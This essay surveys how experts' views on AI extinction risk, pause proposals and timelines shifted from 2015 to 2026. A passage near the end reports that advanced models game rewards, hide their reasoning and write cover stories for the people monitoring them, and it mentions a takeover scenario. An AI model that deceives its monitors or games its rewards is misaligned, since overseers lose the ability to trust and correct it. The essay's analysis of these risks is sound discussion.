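Sutton is also trying to build the successors. In July 2026 he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. The lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton described the design in Shanghai the same week, as reported by Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. The machine would start with almost no built-in human knowledge and learn like an infant, from its actions, its observations and a reward. Sutton wants the machine alone to define the subproblems it works on. It would learn a skill for solving each one, and so come to plan in larger and larger steps. He admitted that nobody can build all of this yet.

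Oren Etzioni objected in 2015 to the assumption that a smart computer would create its own goals. Sutton's design makes that assumption look much less far-fetched, though the machine's subproblems would still serve an external reward.

Andrew Barto, Sutton's closest collaborator, took the other side and signed the statement. The two wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning together. When they won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in March 2025, Barto criticised companies for releasing software to millions of people without safeguards. Both know the field about equally well, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from a difference in technical knowledge.

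Schmidhuber's position changed less than it looks. He called Russell's concerns reasonable in 2015, but went on to discuss his "Gödel machine", a program designed to rewrite its own code only when it can prove that the change serves its original goal. Its maker therefore gets one chance to give it the right goal. He added that other people would give their machines other goals, the machines would compete, and the goals best suited to the physical universe would survive. On this view, one careful team does only limited good by getting its own machine right.

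Schmidhuber raised a similar objection to the pause letter in 2023, this time about governments rather than machines. In *Governments and companies won’t stop the AI race*, he complained that the letter kept using the word "we" when "there is no 'we' that everyone can identify with". He wrote that if you ask ten people what is good, you will hear ten opinions. He argued that each great power would expect its rivals to carry on in secret, and that a moratorium would only hurt Switzerland, where he then worked for a company trying to build general-purpose AI.

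These arguments are about whether a pause would work, not whether superintelligence is safe, and a race that nobody can stop is, if anything, a reason to worry more. Schmidhuber has given more optimistic reasons elsewhere. He told Forbes in May 2023 that nearly all AI research aims to make people's lives longer, healthier and easier. He has also long predicted that superintelligent machines will care mostly about one another and move out into space, where most of the resources are. That prediction may be true in the long run, but it offers little reassurance about what the machines would do with Earth's resources first.

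### The sceptics of 2015

Eric Horvitz, whom journalists had treated as a leading voice of reassurance, signed the statement as Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Alexander had read him correctly. Horvitz had told NPR in 2011 that even a small chance of disaster justified some effort, so he could sign without changing his mind.

Yann LeCun became more dismissive of the risk, at least in tone. In 2015 he thought an AI uprising very unlikely but still worth precautions. He did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk, although Hinton and Bengio, his fellow "godfathers of AI" and co-winners of the 2018 Turing Award, headed the list of signatories, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out. By 2025 he was calling Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "intellectually dishonest" for warning of the dangers while building the same kind of system, according to The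 Decoder. LeCun thought language models were overrated and would lead to a dead end. In October 2026, after leaving Meta to start his own company, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

LeCun's confidence depends partly on his forecast that language models are a dead end, but even if he is right, that would not make other designs safe. He separately argues that engineers will keep future machines obedient by building objectives and guardrails into them. Russell and Bengio would like that to be true, but they don't think anyone yet knows how to do it.

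Andrew Ng also remained sceptical. He said in 2023 that he couldn't see how AI would cause extinction, and discussed this with Hinton that June. Later that year he accused some large companies of encouraging the fear to win rules that would burden open-source competitors, and in 2025 he told start-up founders that human-level AI was overhyped. Etzioni told the New York Times in 2023 that "hypothetical" was too polite a word for talk of existential risk, and then founded an organisation to detect political deepfakes. Michael Littman chaired a panel of AI researchers that reviewed the whole field in 2021. Their report's discussion of the most pressing dangers covered disinformation, discrimination and excessive faith in technical fixes. Someone could share these priorities without agreeing with Littman's blunt dismissal of existential risk in 2015.

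The 2015 argument was still going in October 2026, with a new sceptic, Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who taught at Berkeley for decades. He told the newspaper Libération that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term" and that such talk did great harm when it became the dominant discourse. A young Anthropic employee had just resigned over the existential threat. Asked whether young researchers really worried about this, Jordan replied, "Not among researchers", and blamed the worry on naive people in their twenties at AI companies, many of whom he said weren't really engineers (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

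Jordan may be right about some of the people he has met in Silicon Valley. But as a description of researchers, his answer is much the same as Popular Science's 2015 claim about what "genuine" researchers think, and it is harder to defend now. Russell, his colleague at Berkeley, signed the statement, and many other published researchers in the 2023 survey took the danger seriously.

### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

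In 2015 LeCun cited Bengio for the view that "we have quite a bit of time". Bengio changed his mind after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had believed human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take a few years or a few decades. He said five years would be especially worrying, because nobody would probably have worked out technical safeguards or international agreements by then.

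In an essay that summer, he wrote frankly about why it had taken him so long. He had come across the arguments years earlier, in Russell's book among other places, but had not taken them to heart. He said it is hard to accept that your life's work might do terrible harm, and that thinking about his children and grandchild got him past that resistance.

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls "Scientist AI". It would estimate how likely claims are to be true and have no goals of its own. People could use it to check the plans of more autonomous systems. Bengio agrees with Etzioni's old point that intelligence and autonomy can be separated, and LawZero is trying to put that into practice, but he sees companies racing to combine the two.

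Hinton had been pessimistic for longer, but about how governments would use AI. In 2015 he told a writer for the New Yorker that they would use it to terrorise people, and that he didn't expect human-level AI for many decades. He also remarked that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He said he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

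So Hinton already had the main argument in 2015 but didn't think it was urgent. In April 2023 he resigned from Google so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company, as Fortune (2023) reported. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He changed his mind because a thousand copies of a digital model can each study something different and then share everything they have learned by copying numbers to one another, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. He had spent decades supposing that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain, and he now suspected that the machines already had a better way of learning.

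Hinton's estimates have varied widely since then. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within thirty years. The following spring he compared AI to a cute tiger cub, which you should worry about unless you can be sure it won't turn on you, according to Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. In October 2026 he said, "I'm not a doomer", and put the chance that AI will destroy us at 1 per cent, according to Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*. In the same interview he warned of a "fascist drift" in Silicon Valley, which is close to what had frightened him in 2015.

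I wouldn't read much into the exact numbers. None of them comes from a calculation, and his fall from 10 or 20 per cent to 1 in under two years suggests that such estimates aren't very firm.

The two conversions are nevertheless better evidence than most of the names on either list. Both people had worked in the field for decades without much alarm before they became alarmed, so any tendency of AI to attract people who already believe in superintelligence can't explain their change of mind. They had also helped invent the methods in question, which gave them good reason to prefer the opposite conclusion. This evidence is limited because their views changed most on when human-level AI would arrive, and AI researchers have no special record of getting such dates right.

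### What a signature proves

Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed the statement and regretted it within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons and deserves as much effort as future pandemics get, which he called "a really low bar". But newspapers reported that experts were warning of extinction. He concluded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements. His name was still on the Center's page in October 2024.

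Even the signatories who read the sentence carefully disagree enormously about the size of the risk. Hinton's latest figure is 1 per cent, while Geoffrey Irving puts the risk at about 50 per cent and Roman Yampolskiy at 99. People with any of these estimates could sign the sentence because it gives no probability, date or mechanism.

Hinton's 1 per cent estimate is also consistent with his signature. A 1 per cent chance of killing all of the world's roughly eight billion people amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than enough to make the risk a global priority. So a signature shows that a person was willing to say in public that the risk is too large to ignore, which is roughly what Alexander had claimed about the people on his list.

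Other critics doubted the signatories' motives. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei had signed a warning about technology their own companies were racing to build. Saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, and the fear might lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Timnit Gebru, who researches the social harms of AI, objected to hearing about the danger from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Human Rights Watch wanted scientists to concentrate on harms that were already happening.

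Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, answered the second complaint by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. The other signatories are a partial answer to the complaint about motives. Hinton had given up his job to speak freely, Barto had retired, and most of the professors had no AI company to promote. By 2025, The Decoder reported, Russell was warning that inflated expectations of AI might end in a crash like the dot-com bust, which would be odd if he were trying to promote the industry. And Legg, one of the executives, had written about the dangers of superintelligence in his 2008 dissertation, two years before he helped found DeepMind.

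This is a better defense of the professors than of the companies. An executive can sincerely believe in a danger and still find it useful to mention. The same suspicion also applies to the people who reject the alarm. When LeCun declined to sign, he worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and stood to lose from strict rules. He, Sutton and Schmidhuber have also all had their own companies to promote. A reader who discounts Altman's signature on these grounds should discount their reassurances by about as much.

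## Did the agreement that the post described last?

In 2015 Alexander agreed "whole-heartedly" with the sceptics that anyone demanding bans on AI research was an idiot. In a late 2026 reply, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he said his first choice was for everyone, "including governments", to agree on a mutual pause. Leading believers have since given up all three beliefs that he described as common ground in 2015: that human-level AI was nowhere near, that nobody sensible wanted to stop the research, and that a couple of bright people should start working on the dangers.

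### The distance to human-level AI

One researcher on Alexander's list, Shane Legg of DeepMind, already rejected the first belief. He had said in an interview that human-level AI would be "passed in the mid 2020's", though many people wouldn't accept that it had happened. He expected an AI boom around 2020, then a decade of rapid progress, possibly after a market correction. He thought the risks would start to matter in practice after AI passed the human level, and that things would "get really crazy" at some point between 2025 and 2040.

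The boom came roughly on time. By October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The next month, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) retold Bostrom's cautionary tale about an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The AI turns the Solar System, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. The actual proof caused no such catastrophe. This doesn't refute Bostrom, whose tale was about a far more powerful machine, but it shows that AI could reach one of the great goals of mathematics without first becoming superintelligent.

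Whether Legg was right depends on what a machine has to do to count as human-level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how a panel of AI experts answered a question in spring 2026 that used an unusually demanding definition. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such an AI existed. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' forecasts imply an even chance by roughly the late 2050s.

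| Forecast | What the machine must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, quoted in 2015 | Pass the "human level", which the quotation doesn't define | Mid-2020s |
| Legg, 2023 | The mental tasks that people typically do | Even chance by 2028 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Even chance by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | Beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if this century |

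Much of the difference comes from the word "every" in the panel's test. A machine that proves great theorems but can't plan a difficult case as well as a good social worker fails, so the date depends on the occupation that is hardest for AI to match. The system must also be on sale, which rules out the companies' strongest models. Legg's 2023 definition requires only that AI can do what people typically do, and AI in late 2026 is much closer to that. Even so, his date had slipped by a few years, and his remark that many people wouldn't accept the result makes the original forecast hard to prove wrong. I think he was roughly right about the boom but a little early about the rest.

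The panel's dates may also be too late. It answered before the two mathematical results, and one of its shorter-range forecasts looked too cautious even before polling closed. METR, a group that tests AI systems, rates them by how long the tasks they can complete take a human expert. When polling opened on 20 April, the best system could complete software tasks of an hour and a half with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress expected by December had come in under three weeks, though this is only one benchmark and it covers only software work.

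A late date isn't very reassuring either, because the same experts gave, on average, a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture.

The sceptics' other point, that there was no obvious path to human-level AI, looks worse in hindsight. The commenter on Slate Star Codex who urged Alexander to build a machine-learning model credited recent progress to "simpler statistical approaches with lots and lots of data". He had identified much of the path, but he didn't think anyone believed existing methods would simply scale up.

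Alexander later became a strong defender of scaling. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he recalls a debate from 2022. The psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could fail to add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, doubted it. GPT-4 added them correctly. Alexander now argues that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level.

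Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity, and that any system will be good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replies that the abilities of AI models have risen together from one generation to the next, often without specific training. His record against Pinker is good, but the trend doesn't show when AI would surpass people at everything. Pinker's point about uneven abilities also helps explain why the dates in the table are so far apart.

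In 2015 Alexander could say that believers and sceptics didn't disagree about when human-level AI would arrive, but now they plainly do. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes two schools of thought. One expects a technological revolution on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, with plenty left for people to do. The other thinks AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away.

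### From no bans to a prohibition

Alexander's claim about bans was fair when he made it, except that Musk had called for regulation. In August 2015, GiveWell, a charity evaluator considering whether the field needed donors, took the danger seriously but wrote that advocating regulation "would be premature". It also guessed that funding research would make hasty regulation less likely.

The Future of Life Institute ended that consensus in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter has collected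 31,810 signatures.

Russell and Omohundro, both on the 2015 list, signed it, along with Bengio, Musk and Andrew Barto. The signatories that the Future of Life Institute named in May 2023 also include Victoria Krakovna, who had recommended Alexander's post on the institute's website, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had thanked Alexander for it in the comments. Nate Soares signed as head of MIRI, whose staff had helped Alexander write the post.

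The signatories wanted to stop the most advanced AI research, by law if necessary, which is hard to reconcile with Alexander's assurance that believers didn't want to panic or ban things. They could still deny that they wanted to ban AI research in general, because the letter says that it does not ask for "a pause on AI development in general".

Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said that if the United States stopped, "China wouldn't" (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). He wanted development to continue because the possible benefits were so large, with "comparable resources" put into safety. Bill Gates similarly said that asking one group to pause wouldn't solve the problem. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru and others said the letter drew attention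 away from harms that AI was already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said the letter didn't go far enough, because making AI safe might take decades.

I think Yudkowsky found a real weakness. If nobody knew how to make a system safe beyond a reasonable doubt, six months was unlikely to be enough to find out. Hinton's objection was accurate as a forecast, since the companies carried on and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

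The institute's next demand, the Superintelligence Statement, had no time limit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives 71,390 signatures, while the institute's main website gives 134,015, presumably from a different date.

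The signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Another is the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, who signed ten years after Alexander was amused to find Sutton quoted in one of Beck's books. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That reading is generous, since the proposal uses the word "prohibition", but the prohibition could be lifted if its two conditions were met.

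Hinton may have signed the statement without changing his mind about feasibility. The pause letter would have interrupted work that companies were already doing, whereas the statement concerns machines that don't exist yet and would let companies keep building useful tools. But a prohibition would need China's cooperation at least as much as a six-month pause would have.

The institute also published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because a person can want some regulation and still want to win the race.

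By November 2026 some people inside the leading companies wanted to stop as well. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates at Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said the companies should stop training new models entirely. The sources are anonymous, and nobody has counted how many hold each view. But OpenAI also said publicly that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

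MIRI has changed even more. In 2015 it described its work as "foundational mathematical research". According to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), it launched a publicity campaign against superintelligence in November 2026, with a film intended for cinemas. rcc complained that the campaign never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone.

The case against a halt is still serious. A halt binds only those who accept it, and if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the first dangerous system. A halt also delays whatever good AI would do. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) adds that AI development may be impossible to restart. Recent progress has depended on heavy investment, wolajacy argues, and investors who are scared off may not come back, so a pause would probably become an AI winter, a long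 period with little money or progress. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

The argument about investors is plausible for a long halt but less so for a short one, because existing models would still be valuable afterward. Progress could also continue more slowly as computing gets cheaper, so "never" is too strong. The argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the risk is much more than moderate. The problem of careless rivals is harder to answer, and Alexander's later position depends on it.

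### More than a couple of bright people

In 2015, "a couple of bright people" was a nearly accurate description of the AI risk field. GiveWell put MIRI's 2014 revenue at about $1.2 million and the annual budget of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million. Very little of the work came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. The Future of Life Institute had no paid staff, but it was about to distribute $10 million from Musk, several times what the other two spent in a year.

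Even then, far more people wanted to do the work. The institute received over 300 applications for Musk's money, with requests totaling nearly $100 million. Some applicants may just have needed a grant, but the applications still show that a lack of money limited the work more than a lack of interest did.

By March 2026 the institute had more than 35 full-time staff, according to Hardin, and had begun a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation. One organisation is only a rough guide to a whole field, especially one that now does a good deal of campaigning. But safety work has also moved into the AI companies. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September 2026 that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

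The believers' demands grew faster than their numbers. One of Alexander's commenters in 2015 wanted more than a few smart people working on the problem and joked that this made him "an AI risk fanatic". Hinton also wanted more than that in 2023, when he asked for safety to get resources comparable to those for development. LeCun, who in 2015 had wanted ethics panels and precautions, now says he has no concerns about extinction at all, so no modest research programme would satisfy both him and Hinton.

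### Alexander's own views since 2015

In his follow-up of May 2015, Alexander argued for starting research early, though he was not very confident that useful work was already possible. Some of the problems he described have since appeared. He imagined a machine that tampers with its own record of success, and one that behaves well only while people can switch it off. Mills reports that as models become more capable they get better at gaming their rewards, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. So people could identify these problems before anyone knew what the machines would look like. But Mills also reports that researchers have found no technical solution for the most advanced models.

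In April 2025 Alexander published *AI 2027*, a scenario written with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and three others. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by about the end of that year. In one ending it wipes out humanity, and in the other the leading company slows down in time. This is close to the hard takeoff he described in 2015, but the scenario places it less than three years away. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. It tracks a narrower milestone than human-level AI, a system so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

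Alexander doesn't seem to have published a retrospective on the 2015 post, but his tone has changed. In 2015 he praised AI scientists for not splitting into sides that call each other alarmists and ostriches. In his letter to Pinker, he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels.

Alexander's most disputed recent essay, "Against SURA", appeared in autumn 2026. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the idea that people who think their company is recklessly building something deadly should stop and warn the world. Alexander opposes a campaign focused on this. He still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, and his second choice is a pause that the most safety-minded companies agree among themselves. If both fail, he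 wants to keep open the option of those companies racing ahead, using their lead to make the technology safer, and releasing it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

Buterin, who has admired Alexander since his teens, thinks this last plan amounts to an openly domineering one: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we must build it first. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Alexander would much rather nobody raced. But until it slowed down, a company following the plan would look to its rivals like any other racer, and they would have the same reason to speed up.

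Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. He proposes that one company stop its work on capabilities, move the staff to safety and products, and start training again if nobody follows. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving also doubts that a deal in which each company pauses only if the others do would be easier to get, because companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, since the company that paused would have to judge from similar evidence whether anyone had followed.
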